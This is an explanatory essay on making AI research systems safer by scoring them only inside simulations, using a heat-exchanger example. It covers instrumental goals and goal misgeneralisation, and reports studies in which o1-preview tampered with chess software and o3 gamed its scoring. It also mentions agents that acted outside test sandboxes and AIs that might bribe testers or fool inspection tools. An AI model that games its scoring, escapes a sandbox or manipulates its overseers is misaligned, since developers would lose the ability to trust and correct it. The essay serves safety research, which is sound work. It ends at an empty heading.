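# Using simulated worlds to make AI optimisation safe for scientific and engineering research

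## What is being proposed, and what danger is it meant to avoid?

Several researchers have proposed making powerful AI safer by confining its aims to a simulated world. This is a computed model, such as a physics engine, a proof checker or a learned predictor, in which a program can test and score candidate answers. The AI searches for the design, proof or plan that scores best in the model. People then take a limited result out of the computer and decide what to do with it. Advocates hope that such a system could do valuable research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) without having any reason to steer events outside the computer. Versions of the idea appear in forum posts, research papers and a British funding programme, and each restricts something different.

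### Searching over outputs

Optimisation over outputs means searching the possible answers an AI could give for the one that scores highest on some measure. In *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2019) reduced the idea to an imaginary box that takes in a scoring program and, using little computation, returns the input that program scores highest. He then showed how easily someone could use the box to make an unsafe AI. The builder collects data from many sensors, one of which carries a reward signal, and uses the box to find a program that predicts the data well. The builder then uses the box again to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that gets a high reward when it interacts with the predicting program. Searching inside a model is not enough to make an AI safe, since this design already does that. Its model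 covers the AI's real surroundings, including the reward signal, so a policy that does well in the model is a policy for acting on those surroundings.

The design of a heat exchanger shows where the trouble comes from. A heat exchanger passes heat from a hot fluid to a cold one through a metal wall, without mixing the two. Suppose a firm wants to recover heat from a factory's waste water and asks an AI for a design document, y. The firm could ask for the document with the best consequences:

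choose y to maximise E[U(real future) | y]

U is a utility function, a rule that gives a number to each possible outcome. Here it might be the heat that the firm's exchangers recover over the next ten years. E is the expected value, the average of U over possible futures, each weighted by its probability if the AI produces y. The firm has given the AI a real-world goal, meaning that whether it is achieved depends on what happens outside the computer.

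A good exchanger raises that average, but so does a mediocre one with a cover letter so persuasive that the firm installs it in forty plants. A document that convinced the engineers to rent the AI more computers, or to let it run the plant, might raise the average even more, because the AI could then keep raising it for years. The formula gives an honest design no advantage over these alternatives, and a stronger search considers more of them.

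More computing power would help an AI achieve almost any real-world goal, and so would not being switched off. Writers on AI safety call such things instrumental goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that existing arguments and case studies strongly suggest self-preservation and power-seeking will emerge whatever goal an AI starts with. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Hibbard gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to play chess as well as possible. It might take apart infrastructure and human bodies for material to enlarge its circuits. He prefers the phrase "unintended instrumental actions", because the machine acts only to maximise its utility function and the harm is a by-product. *AI Risk Demos* supports this point with small demonstrations in which a standard search method, moving around a grid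 of squares to collect rewards, finds bad solutions without any ill intent. These demonstrations cannot show how often a capable system would find such a solution in a factory.

Limiting an AI to answering questions may not be enough to make it safe. Researchers call such a system an oracle. Bengio and colleagues point out that people act on an oracle's answers, so an oracle with a real-world goal could pursue that goal through them. If the goal were long-run accuracy, a good strategy might be to make the world more predictable. A subtler problem arises even if the oracle only tries to predict correctly. A forecast that one exchanger design will become the industry standard may persuade manufacturers to adopt it, and a forecast naming a rival design might have come true in the same way. If either forecast would be correct once published, the oracle in effect chooses which design becomes the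 standard.

### Moving the score into a simulation

The proposal changes what the search maximises:

choose y to maximise U(Sim(y))

Sim is a fixed program that takes a design and computes how it would behave, and U depends only on Sim's output. If Sim has random elements, the score can be an average over many runs, which still doesn't depend on the real future. A persuasive cover letter adds nothing to the score, because the simulation contains no readers. It also contains no factory to run or computers to rent.

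People begin by specifying the task. For the exchanger, they might ask for 50 kilowatts of heat to pass between two streams of water, at given temperatures and flow rates, inside a suitcase-sized box. They also want to spend little on copper and pumping. U combines these goals into one number, which rises with the heat transferred and falls with the mass of metal and the pressure the water loses.

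Then they build the simulation, which for this task solves the equations of fluid flow and heat conduction using measured properties of water and copper. The simulation is a small world model, meaning an explicit description of how part of the world behaves that a program can use to predict the effects of a plan.

The search generates a shape, runs Sim, reads the score, changes the shape and tries again, perhaps millions of times. It could be a simple routine that nudges the channel walls, or a large neural network trained on thousands of earlier design tasks. The more ambitious versions of the proposal would use something like the neural network.

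When the search stops, people extract a design in a format they fixed beforehand, such as a table of channel widths and wall thicknesses plus one alloy from a list. They don't have to take the highest-scoring design, because a satisficing one, which only has to score above a set threshold, may serve the factory just as well. Engineers then inspect the table, check it with a second solver, build a prototype and measure it on a test bench. Until they read the table, the design has affected nothing outside the computer that ran the search.

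### The score and the goal an AI learns

For the simple routine, the second formula describes nearly all of what the system optimises for. The developers of a neural network write down only a training objective, which is the score they use to train it. Training then adjusts the network's internal parameters until it scores well. The learned goal, which nobody writes down, is whatever the network pursues afterwards.

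Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, divides the safety problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment concerns whether people would like a model that really was trying to optimise the training objective. Inner alignment concerns whether training produces a model that is trying to optimise that objective at all. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger explained his term "mesa-optimization". Training is a search for a model, and the model it finds may also be carrying out a search, with its own target. He also granted that optimisation is notoriously hard to define, which makes it harder to say when a network is doing it.

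In the exchanger example, suppose the developers reward a network for high values of U(Sim(y)) over ten thousand practice tasks. The network might come to aim at good simulated exchangers, or it might aim at a large number in the part of the computer's memory that holds the score. During training the two goals can lead to identical designs, so the developers cannot use the score to tell them apart. But the second goal is a real-world goal, because the memory is a physical object that somebody could in principle tamper with or protect from interference. Bengio and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an AI behaves as intended throughout training and safety testing but stops doing so once people put it to use. They distinguish this from a badly specified goal, because it can happen even when the developers have specified their goal perfectly.

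So the second formula can be a sound training objective without determining what goal the AI learns. Much of the dispute over the proposal is about how likely the learned goal is to differ from the training objective, and what else developers could restrict in case it does.

### Versions of the idea

Forum discussions of optimisers in toy worlds propose restricting the AI's goal. The AI tries to arrange a small, self-contained world with physics much like ours, and people watch and copy what works. STEM AI, which Hubinger describes in his survey, instead restricts what the AI learns about. Developers train a model purely on abstract science, engineering and mathematics problems, then use tools to inspect its internal workings and check that its reasoning is confined to these subjects. In particular, it should lack a human model, which is an internal ability to predict what people believe,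 want and do.

Under Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, people accept an AI's proposed solution only if it comes with computer-checkable evidence that it meets a safety specification according to an explicit world model. Scientist AI, proposed by Bengio and colleagues, restricts the AI's agency. It would explain data and estimate probabilities instead of pursuing goals, and its training objective would not depend on real-world outcomes.

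All four pay a performance penalty, the usefulness lost by restricting an AI in this way, compared with an unrestricted one.

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made an early, related proposal with a different purpose, which was to test designs for AI systems before anyone put them to use. He described this "decision support system" in a paper, *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, and later in a book whose first version dates from 2014. A first agent observes the world without acting in it, while many separate AIs of roughly human ability, which Hibbard takes to be safe, interact with people and objects to provide examples of actions and their effects. The agent then infers the most probable program that could have produced this record. It favours short programs, since each extra bit of length divides a program's prior probability by four. Hibbard offers a proof that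 this agent will report its model accurately and do nothing else.

The inferred program becomes a simulated environment, with simulated people in it, where the AI design under test acts. The AI's utility function refers only to the simulated history. Hibbard argues that an agent with a utility function about the real world might work out that it was being tested and manipulate the testers. Even an agent whose utility function was limited to the simulation could try to bribe the testers, promising to serve them in the real world if they altered the simulation in its favour. His design therefore finishes the simulation before anyone looks at it and sets the agent's utility to zero for anything after the end, so that help from the testers would always come too late. Hibbard calls these issues subtle and does not claim to have resolved them completely. He considers the testers the greatest risk,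 since they might be tempted to modify the system to act in the real world on their behalf.

Hibbard's simulation only had to show what kind of world an AI design would steer towards, given the AI's own beliefs, so it did not have to be right about the future. A firm that means to build the heat exchanger also needs its simulation to predict accurately how the real one will perform.

### Four requirements

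For the proposal to be both safe and useful, four things have to hold.

1. The score must depend on the simulation alone. A developer who adds a bonus for designs that engineers approve has put the engineers back into the formula, and with them the reward for persuasion. Test-bench results raise the same problem if they feed into the score. Engineers may still use them to correct Sim between searches, though over many rounds that too becomes a path by which an output can affect later scores.

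2. Dangerous knowledge must be absent. This covers human models, and also facts about the AI's own situation, such as which computer it runs on and who will read the result. A system that knew none of this could hardly write the persuasive cover letter, even if a fault in training had given it a reason to.

3. The result that leaves must be limited. Hibbard cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who concluded that information will inevitably flow in both directions between a simulated world and the real one. People can still control how much flows out and in what form. A table of dimensions gives an AI far less room to influence its readers than a free-form report, or a piece of software that the firm would have to run.

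4. The simulation must be accurate enough. The simulation gap is the difference between how a design behaves in the simulated world and how it behaves when built: a solver that assumes perfectly clean water will approve narrow channels that clog within weeks. A strong search makes matters worse through simulator exploitation, which means scoring well by using an error in the simulation, so that the result fails in reality. If the solver underestimates the pressure lost in very thin channels, the search will tend to fill the exchanger with them. Engineers can repair these faults by adding more physics. For a medical trial, accuracy would mean simulating patients and doctors, and the simulation would then contain much of the knowledge about people that the AI is supposed to lack.

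## Would an AI that optimises inside a simulation leave the real world alone?

Scoring a design by Sim(y) instead of by the real future removes the reward for a persuasive cover letter. But the simulation still runs on a real computer that people own and can switch off. An AI could raise its score by finding a better heat exchanger, or it could try to gain control of that computer. Whether a capable system would try this depends on exactly what it is optimising, and people can describe the same search in two ways.

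### Physical and abstract readings

The toy-world proposal dates from a forum post of July 2018. On a physical reading, the AI is a program that tries to change the part of a computer's memory that holds the toy world, so anything that gave it more control over the computer would help it. On an abstract reading, the AI and the toy world are both mathematical processes, and the computer only lets people see how they unfold. Tampering with the computer would then not change the toy world, just as bribing a calculator's owner to make it display 400 would not change the product of 17 and 23, which is 391.

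The proposer relied on the abstract reading. Suppose that mathematics fully defines the small world, that this world contains the AI itself, running on idealised hardware, and that people simulate all of it. The AI considers showing the spectators something that would persuade them to give it more computing power. Real spectators might well be persuaded and plug in more processors, which the program running on them could use to manipulate the simulation. But the small world contains no spectators or spare processors, so the plan would waste computation there. An AI that plans well would therefore discard it, and an accurate simulation of that AI must discard it too.

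Hibbard's worry about bribed testers applies only on the physical reading. On the abstract reading, testers who accepted the bribe would be running a different simulation, so the AI would gain nothing in the one it cared about.

A sceptic in the discussion still objected that the AI could use extra computing power for its own thinking, without touching the toy world, and would probably do better as a result. To rule this out, developers would need an AI that aims at whatever results from running itself, unmodified and with no added computing power, on the toy world, which the sceptic thought would be very hard to achieve. The proposer answered that the AI is an abstract process too. If spectators run a similar AI on a bigger computer, they have started another process, and the original has no more influence over its toy world than before. The sceptic thought this sounded fatalistic and was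 hard to reconcile with an agent that has preferences. The proposer then restated the argument in terms of the toy world. The sceptic found that clearer, but wasn't sure which beliefs it had changed.

Developers can resolve part of this disagreement by specifying exactly what the search should return. If they ask for the best exchanger that a particular program finds in ten million steps, the answer is mathematically fixed, and a faster computer only delivers it sooner. If they ask for the highest score the program can reach by Friday, a faster computer raises that score, so more computing power becomes useful and the sceptic's objection applies. For a simple search routine, fixing the number of steps is enough to answer the objection.

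The question is harder to settle for a neural network that has learned how to search. On the abstract reading, the AI is like someone playing a video game through a screen and a controller, who can choose good moves without thinking about their own brain. But a real network is in the same physical world as its processor, its memory and its spectators. The 2018 argument shows that an AI with a goal about an abstract process would have no reason to manipulate anyone, but it does not give developers a way to train an AI that has such a goal.

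### Is scientific research like chess?

A longer dispute concerned whether useful research can have a goal of this kind at all. In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) argued that AIs able to automate scientific projects on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project will pursue unintended and catastrophic goals if developers create them with current methods. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group, but wrote in their own names.

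People can only specify such projects by their outcomes, according to Barnett and Gillen. Someone who follows exact instructions for baking a cake is doing a task specified mostly by its steps. Someone who is told only to produce a cake has to work out the steps. Nobody can list the steps that lead to a cancer cure, so people can only describe what a cure would do: remove the cancer cells and leave the patient otherwise unharmed. Barnett and Gillen call a goal consequentialist if success depends on actions only through the future state those actions bring about. In symbols:

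P(success | future state, actions) = P(success | future state)

Once someone knows how things turned out, learning which actions came first tells them nothing more about whether the AI met its goal.

Barnett and Gillen next argue that no developer could write down in advance a response to every obstacle. The designer of a fusion rocket, for example, may have to test a supplier's steel, find it too weak, and then renegotiate or switch suppliers. A capable AI therefore has to work out new strategies as it goes, and a new strategy is good if it still leads to the outcome. They conclude that an AI able to do hard science will behave, at least approximately, as though it were pursuing outcomes in the real world.

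The exchanger search has the same structure as Barnett and Gillen's formula, with Sim(y) in place of the future state. The table of dimensions affects the score only through the simulated performance, so the search is consequentialist about a simulated outcome. Their argument undermines the proposal only if hard science requires the score to depend on the real future.

A commenter on the report argued that an AI's optimisation need not extend to the real world. A chess AI reliably picks strong moves but doesn't try to avoid being turned off, because its optimisation stays within the game. Developers could similarly reward a research AI for the scientific merit of its outputs, judged by a standard that ignores their later effects. An AI that sets out to build a fusion rocket would be dangerous unless its developers took unusual precautions, but an AI that designs one from general principles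 probably would not be, provided nobody had tuned the design to bring about some exact effect in the world.

Barnett gave several reasons why this would be extremely hard to achieve with an AI capable of science. Experimental science involves measuring things and revising experiments, which are real-world tasks. Current simulations are not good enough for a fusion rocket, so someone would have to run experiments to improve them. Scientific merit is also not a precise mathematical quantity. People judge a document by how it helps their project and whether they find it convincing, so a score based on their judgement makes the objective depend on people again. He saw less difficulty in mathematics, where developers might be able to train an AI on mathematical objectives alone.

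The commenter conceded that an AI doing every part of science, including experiments, would be dangerous, but this did not rule out an assistant that thinks up theories and leaves the experiments to people. To test for direct danger, as opposed to misuse, the commenter proposed asking whether the AI chooses an output because of the specific effects it will have in the future. A reactor design will affect the world if somebody builds the reactor, but if training never rewarded designs for those effects, it has not selected designs that produce them.

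The commenter expected this kind of safety by default, because predicting the future of the world and choosing outputs by their effects on it is a complicated way to solve a problem. If a problem can be solved without such prediction, training should find that simpler solution.

Gillen agreed that such problems exist and named formal proof search as one, since a proof checker accepts or rejects each line by fixed rules, whatever happens afterwards. He said current chess programs are safe because the rules make it easy to specify which moves a program may consider, and because modelling anything beyond the board brings no benefit. Designing a fusion rocket has neither advantage. To reject a design that would fail because of weaknesses in the metal, an AI has to consider what happens when somebody makes the part. Gillen therefore thought considering real consequences was the simplest approach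 to such a task.

Gillen allowed for what he called a kind of loophole. An AI might define a good rocket as one that performs well when hypothetical people build it in a hypothetical universe. That universe would be similar enough to the real one to define the task, but different enough that a bad goal within it would not produce coherent bad actions in reality. The commenter said that this was more or less the idea, at least for engineering. But Gillen couldn't see why this approach would be simpler, because pursuing an outcome in a hypothetical universe seemed to him to need as long a description and as much computation as pursuing the same outcome in the real one.

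In reply, the commenter narrowed the claim to problems whose solutions don't depend on real effects, such as a design task in a simulator. Once developers have posed such a problem, the commenter argued, an AI that solves it without considering real effects is simpler than one that also considers them. The commenter also warned that a simulation could resemble reality closely enough to be risky. A simulator for building fusion reactors, for instance, should perhaps leave out detailed political risks, such as people trying to block construction.

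This narrower claim is plausible for the heat exchanger. The equations of flow and heat conduction define the task, and an AI that also modelled the factory's managers would do extra work without scoring higher. Gillen's last reply concerned tasks that nobody knows how to pose in this way. For a cancer cure, developers know how to define success only in terms of real patients being alive and healthy. Another definition might exist, but he expected it to be complicated. He also thought that the amount of computation an AI uses mattered little compared with how well it copes with new obstacles. An AI confined to a world model that people designed would be unable to consider such obstacles.

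The same field can contain both kinds of task. Another commenter pointed out that "design a fusion rocket" covers several levels of quality. One level is a set of instructions good enough for moderately competent engineers to launch the rocket on the first attempt. The commenter thought an AI that could write such instructions would have everything it needed to be dangerous. It would presumably have to anticipate the engineers' mistakes. An AI would need much less capability to produce a table of dimensions for experts to check and test.

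Barnett and Gillen do not claim that a safe science AI is impossible in principle. They accept that AIs can be both safe and economically useful on easier tasks, such as writing relatively simple code, but don't expect those AIs to speed up research dramatically. In a later comment on the report, Gillen said that he now usually stresses an AI's need for true beliefs about reality rather than its need for certain types of goal, though he regards the two arguments as ultimately the same. The change of emphasis matters for a simulated-world optimiser, because an AI can hold accurate beliefs about steel without having any goals for the steel industry. The commenter had made a similar point, that knowing about the world differs from forming goals about it.

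### The score is stored on a physical machine

Even for a well-posed task like the exchanger, an AI's training depends on at least one thing in the real world, the memory that stores the score. If something altered the stored score, training would reinforce whatever behaviour had led to the altered score.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes the extreme case for a reinforcement-learning agent, an AI that learns to choose actions that bring it reward. If such an agent took over the world and neutralised everyone who could threaten it, it could control its own reward and keep it at the maximum for the rest of its lifetime. On this account, hijacking the reward is correct behaviour for a reward maximiser rather than a malfunction. The paper relates this to Goodhart's law, that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control.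 Here the regularity is the link between receiving reward and completing the task.

An AI that designs heat exchangers would need a way to reach the memory that holds its score in order to change it. A routine that tries out tables of channel widths has no such access, because the solver treats each table as a list of numbers. No choice of widths will change that memory unless the solver's code has a serious fault. The AI could have access if its candidate outputs are programs that the computer runs, or if it works as an agent that edits files and starts the solver itself.

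Training would also have to favour tampering. The commenter on Barnett and Gillen's report gave a reason to doubt that it would, at least for a system trained only on chess. Any computation the system uses on things outside the game leaves less for playing well, and a partial plan to change the score brings no reward. Training therefore removes such computation long before it could develop into a way of subverting the training process. The argument is persuasive for a network that starts untrained and only ever receives board positions as input, but weaker for one that has already learned a great deal about computers, since it may need very little further training to find a plan that works.

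Experiments with language models suggest this difference matters. Bondarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, gave several models access to a computer and told them to win against a strong chess engine. In more than a third of its games, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to win by interfering with the software that ran the game. DeepSeek's R1 did so in about a tenth. The older models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried it only after the researchers told them normal play would not work.

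METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported related behaviour in OpenAI's o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR gave o3 programming and research tasks with automatic scoring, then looked for runs in which it had exploited or tampered with the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. These made up about 30% of runs on one set of research-engineering tasks, but less than 1% on a larger and more varied set. METR suggested that the rate may have been higher on the research-engineering tasks because o3 could read all of the scoring code in those tasks.

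Playing a game as closed as chess did not confine these models, because they had learned from a huge range of human writing, had tools, and received the game as software on a computer they could operate. These results are therefore weak evidence about a conventional chess engine or a routine that adjusts channel walls, but they are directly relevant to a plan to give a general language model a physics simulator and ask for high scores. The models' goals remain uncertain. A model that interferes with a game may be pursuing a high score for its own sake, or it may have interpreted "win" as permission to use any method.

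In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents being tested in supposedly isolated settings had acted on real computer systems outside them. These incidents show that a capable agent won't necessarily stay within a boundary just because its testers believe one exists, and that the boundary may have gaps. But the agents had tools and tasks that involved operating computers. An optimiser that can only return a table of dimensions has no comparable way to act, so the incidents do not show that it would try to leave its simulation. Developers could not rely on this difference if they built the optimiser from a similar agent and left the tools in place.

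### Results from built designs can return to training

The real world can also enter the objective after the search has finished. Suppose an AI produces a hundred exchanger designs, all with the same simulated score. Fifty are plain tables, and the other fifty include a reassuring note about how easy the exchanger is to maintain. The firm's engineers build ten of the plain designs and thirty of the reassuring ones. Four out of five work in each group, so eight plain designs and twenty-four reassuring ones succeed. If the developers now reward the AI for every exchanger that works, the reassuring designs receive three times as much reward, although they are no better as exchangers. The objective then includes whatever makes engineers choose a design, even if nobody decided that it should.

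Ordinary correction can have a similar effect. In another forum discussion, about AIs that only produce plans, one participant distinguished two standards a search might use. The first is whether the plan would lead to many paperclips, a common example of a pointless goal in writing on AI safety. The second is whether showing the plan to people would lead to many paperclips. Under the first standard, people's reactions to seeing the plan don't affect its score. The other participant replied that the difference would last only a very short time, because people would notice manipulative plans and act to discourage them. A plan would then do well only if people accepted it, so the search would be selecting partly for their reaction.

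The reply is overstated, because developers can respond to a bad plan without training the AI on their response. They can discard the plan or change the rules on what a plan may contain. But each time developers do train the system on people's reactions, they move it in the direction the participant described, and a developer under pressure to improve a product will have reasons to do so.

Using test-bench results only to correct Sim is safer, but it still lets one search affect the next. A design that breaks in an unusual way might lead engineers to change the pressure equation, and the new equation might make high scores easier to reach. An AI would have reason to exploit this only if it cared about scores in later searches. Developers can avoid rewarding the AI for caring about them by crediting each design only with its own simulated score, calculated before anyone builds it. This does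 not guarantee that the AI will learn to ignore later searches.

A commenter on Barnett and Gillen's report suggested that even a system trained only within its own domain might come under some pressure from costs outside it, such as the price of computing or of synthesising a chemical. The commenter expected this pressure to be several orders of magnitude weaker than the pressure from the task, and unimportant until AI became almost unimaginably capable. Feedback that developers add deliberately is a greater concern.

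### The learned goal can be wider than the task

Even if the developers protect the score from tampering and never train on results from the factory, the AI may have learned a goal that extends beyond the simulation, because training cannot distinguish between goals that lead to the same designs. Barnett and Gillen expect such goals to lead to different behaviour when the AI meets a new situation, acquires a new skill, runs for longer than before or does work that people can no longer easily check.

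In the forum exchange, Barnett used humans as an analogy. If people discovered that they were living in a simulation, they could easily form goals about the world outside it, most obviously making sure that the simulators didn't turn them off. He thought chess programs had no such goals only because they were too dumb. The commenter agreed about people but argued that a system trained solely on chess would never consider anything beyond the game, however large the system was, because nothing in its training would reward it for doing so. The commenter said the same of mathematics in general, except where the mathematics comes from real-world data or has the AI study itself.

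The analogy shows that a mind inside a simulation could care about what lies outside, but it gives little guidance on how likely a trained network is to do so. Evolution shaped people to protect themselves and plan for the future long before any of them wondered whether they lived in a simulation. An exchanger optimiser would not have that history unless its training supplied something similar.

Having many possible goals doesn't make a dangerous one likely either, since training may strongly favour some goals over others. Barnett and Gillen note that simpler goals should be more likely to come out as intended, which partly agrees with the commenter. They call a goal simple if the training algorithm is biased towards it, whether or not it has a short description. A network trained from scratch on simulated exchangers has little from which to form a goal about the real world, and high simulated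 performance may well be the simplest goal it could learn.

However, developers may not want to train an AI from scratch. Barnett observed that an AI trained by something like today's methods would first learn from a large part of the internet, and he thought it extremely plausible that it would form goals based on what it learned there. Such a network already represents people, computers and companies, so a goal involving them would add much less complexity than it would in a chess engine. Nobody has shown which goal training favours in that case. Developers could try to remove the AI's models of humans, but Barnett pointed out that even mathematics textbooks contain information about the world, since people write them and fill them with examples.

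Continued learning adds to the uncertainty. Barnett and Gillen argue that an AI doing novel science must learn facts and skills it lacked when training ended, so its abilities change while people are using it. In his later comment, Gillen said he thinks people usually miss that an advanced AI learns and grows in ways training doesn't fully determine. The commenter saw a related danger in self-modification. An AI with a slight tendency towards some real-world goal would have a reason to strengthen that tendency when it rewrote itself. Its other tendencies would give it no reason to preserve them, so the real-world goal could come to dominate. Developers can avoid this process by freezing a network after training and using it only for exchanger tasks, but the network would then lose much of the ability Gillen considered most important, which is dealing with new obstacles.

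### Scientist AI and requests for plans

Bengio and colleagues try to make unintended goals less likely by changing what developers train an AI to do. Their Scientist AI would have a world model that generates theories to explain the available data, and an inference system that uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is correct.

An engineer might ask how likely a certain channel in the exchanger is to clog within a year, given a description of the water. The ideal answer is the average prediction of the competing theories, with each theory weighted by how probable the data make it. For a given set of data and starting assumptions, this calculation has one result. If the result is 30%, the training objective penalises an answer of 10%, even if the lower figure would lead the firm to buy the exchanger. The search for high-scoring designs is less constrained,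 because thousands of different tables may score almost equally well. An AI with a hidden preference could choose the table it prefers with almost no loss of score.

Keeping real-world outcomes out of the training objective does not guarantee that the network will not optimise for them. A real network only approximates the ideal calculation, and its errors might follow a pattern that serves some other goal. Training would penalise any such errors it detected, but it would not prove that none remained. The system must also be unable to influence its data. If its answers influenced which measurements people collected next, and the developers rewarded it for predicting those measurements, its answers would affect its reward through the real world.

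Bengio and colleagues themselves add a caveat about requests for plans of action. A probability is enough to answer how likely a channel is to clog, but asking what the firm should do to get its exchangers into forty factories within ten years calls for a sequence of actions, and the quality of the answer depends on its effects on managers, suppliers and competitors. Someone who repeatedly asked this question, carried out each answer and reported back would have built an agent that acts through a person. The component that estimated the probabilities might have no goal, but the user's question would have supplied one.

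## What must the AI not know, and can that knowledge be withheld?

An AI with no concept of people or of the computer it runs on would have trouble forming a goal about either. Several researchers have therefore proposed controlling what an AI learns as well as how developers score it. They disagree about which facts are dangerous, and the more facts they rule out, the less science developers can teach the AI.

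### STEM AI

Hubinger's STEM AI would train on problems such as proving theorems or predicting how a protein folds. Developers would use transparency tools, which inspect a network's internal reasoning, to keep that reasoning confined to those problems. If they found that part of a network trained to design heat exchangers was modelling who would read the design, they could discard the network and train another.

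This inspection matters because Hubinger doesn't expect the training objective alone to make the system safe. He thinks the best STEM AIs trained with unlimited data, computing power and time would likely have instrumental goals that put them at odds with people, so he considers STEM AI probably not outer-aligned. It might still be safe overall if a real network, trained for a limited time, never begins to consider anything beyond the problems it is given.

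Even a network that stays within its sandbox could create another model that does not. Suppose the firm wants control software as well as a table of dimensions. The network might try many small learning programs and pick the one that best controls a simulated exchanger. Once installed in the factory, that program could learn about the pumps, the operators and its own off switch, even if the network that designed it had never modelled them. Hubinger says that every attempt at inner alignment faces some version of this problem, but that it is especially troublesome here.

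He considers two remedies. Developers could try to prevent all mesa-optimization, so that the network never carries out its own search. They could instead allow internal searches but make sure each one is myopic, meaning that it picks an output by a fixed standard and not by what the output will lead to. For example, a network is myopic if it picks a table of channel widths for its simulated score, but not if it picks the table because it will bring in more design work.

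Hubinger hopes that leaving out human models would make either condition easier to enforce, since a network that models an agent such as a person is more likely to become agentic itself. Developers would still have to check that the condition holds. In discussing other proposals in the same survey, he warns that a deceptive model could try to trick transparency tools, and that myopia could be much harder to verify over a whole task than over a single step.

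### The case against human models

Hubinger refers to *Thoughts on Human Models* for the benefits of leaving out human models. The post is by Ramana Kumar, a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who are mainly concerned with inspection. They imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. The city's planners first try it on invented city data, and the designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and figures. The planners' approval is weaker evidence that a design is good if the AI has a human model, because the AI then also knows what planners find convincing. Without a human model, it must have produced a convincing design mostly by knowing about transit.

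Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose half of an AI's exchanger designs are good and engineers approve 90% of the good ones. If they approve only 10% of the bad ones, an approved design has a 90% chance of being good. Now suppose the AI knows what engineers tend to overlook, and 80% of its bad designs pass. An approved design then has only about a 53% chance of being good, even though the engineers inspect just as carefully.

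Leaving out human models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because repeated corrections can still favour a version that fools the developers. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when people step in. An AI with a human model can use its knowledge of the inspectors every time it compares two designs.

They also argue that programming errors are more dangerous in a system that knows about people. If a bug made an AI pursue an objective without limit, an abstract puzzle score would be a safer objective than a measure of human preferences with its sign reversed. A good model of human psychology would also help a faulty system manipulate people or hide what it was doing. Even a system that cared about human values could be a liability if it were poorly secured, because outsiders could threaten those values to influence it. A detailed enough model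 of a person might also be able to suffer.

Kumar and Garrabrant do not consider these arguments decisive, and they describe several drawbacks of avoiding human models. Without a human model, an AI cannot work out what people meant, so somebody has to turn each useful task into a precise specification that doesn't refer to people. Such specifications usually leave something out. A heat exchanger might transfer 50 kilowatts but whistle unbearably, because nobody included noise in the score. For some tasks, the best approach may be to copy aspects of human thinking, which could be hard to do without also copying information about what people want.

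A critic who later debated the post with Garrabrant raised another problem. An AI whose reasoning has to satisfy human overseers will probably learn about them. Developers who want to avoid human models may therefore have to give up a valuable form of oversight. STEM AI partly avoids this conflict if developers use their tools only to inspect finished networks and never train on the results. But discarding the networks that fail inspection still creates the weaker kind of pressure that Kumar and Garrabrant describe.

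### The octopus test

Removing every text about people would still leave clues in the problems themselves. *Side-channels* (2022), by the AI-safety researcher who posts as davidad, proposes a stricter standard to stop an AI built for one task from learning particular facts about subjects such as human psychology, virology or biochemistry. Under this standard, developers would train the AI only on inputs that would be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds had built it. These octopuses are made of organosilicon (compounds of silicon and carbon), and atoms in their universe obey the Bohr model, a 1913 theory in which electrons circle the nucleus in fixed orbits.

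Bayes' theorem shows why the test would work. An AI that is unsure which universe it is in should update its odds when it receives an input x:

odds(ours | x) = odds(ours) × P(x | ours) / P(x | octopus)

If x is equally likely in both universes, the fraction equals 1 and the odds stay the same. If x is twice as likely in ours, the AI gains one bit of evidence. Bits from independent inputs add up, so a million problems that each reveal a thousandth of a bit would together reveal a thousand bits.

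His best example of a safe input is the game of Go, provided the program learns by playing against itself. He also suggests a simulator of Newtonian physics with randomly shaped objects, which would be more useful for engineering but might carry more risk. Most scientific inputs, such as theorems, protein structures and chip layouts, are harder to classify.

A theorem comes close to passing. There are infinitely many prime numbers in the octopuses' universe too, and a formal proof would follow the same logic. But a library of theorems reveals which questions its authors found interesting and which steps they thought too obvious to write out. Numbers in base ten might even hint that they have ten fingers. Developers could avoid these clues by generating statements at random, but mathematicians would have little use for most of the proofs.

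A protein structure clearly fails, because it lists the positions of thousands of atoms, and the distances between them depend on chemical bonds that the Bohr model cannot explain. An AI could learn a lot from the structure about life on Earth and, if the protein is human, about the human body, but almost nothing about what people believe or want. A large collection of structures would reveal a little more, because researchers tend to study proteins involved in diseases they hope to cure.

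A chip layout also reveals things the AI must not know, and it reveals more about people and about the AI's own situation. The width of the wires shows how precisely the chip's makers can manufacture, and the arrangement of memory and arithmetic units shows what they want to calculate. If the chip is meant for training neural networks, the layout may describe the machine the AI is running on. Developers could hide most of this by giving the AI an abstract puzzle, in which it arranges rectangles so that the lines connecting them are as short as possible, but the sizes and connections would still come from a real chip.

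The heat exchanger also fails, because its solver uses the measured properties of water and copper. That may not matter much, since knowing how copper conducts heat does not help anyone manipulate an engineer. The test helps developers find information they overlooked, but they still have to decide whether it is dangerous.

In a forum discussion of STEM AI, one commenter doubted that abstract problems could be free of information about people, because their format and range would probably reveal something about human technology and psychology. Kumar and Garrabrant had made the same point about puzzles, which contain traces of whoever designed them. The commenter still thought abstract problems much safer than unrestricted data, and that seems right. An AI could learn from such problems that its makers like prime numbers and still be far from knowing how to persuade them. But nobody knows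 how many such clues a very capable AI would need to work that out, and the number might depend on how capable it is.

### Can the hardware give the AI information?

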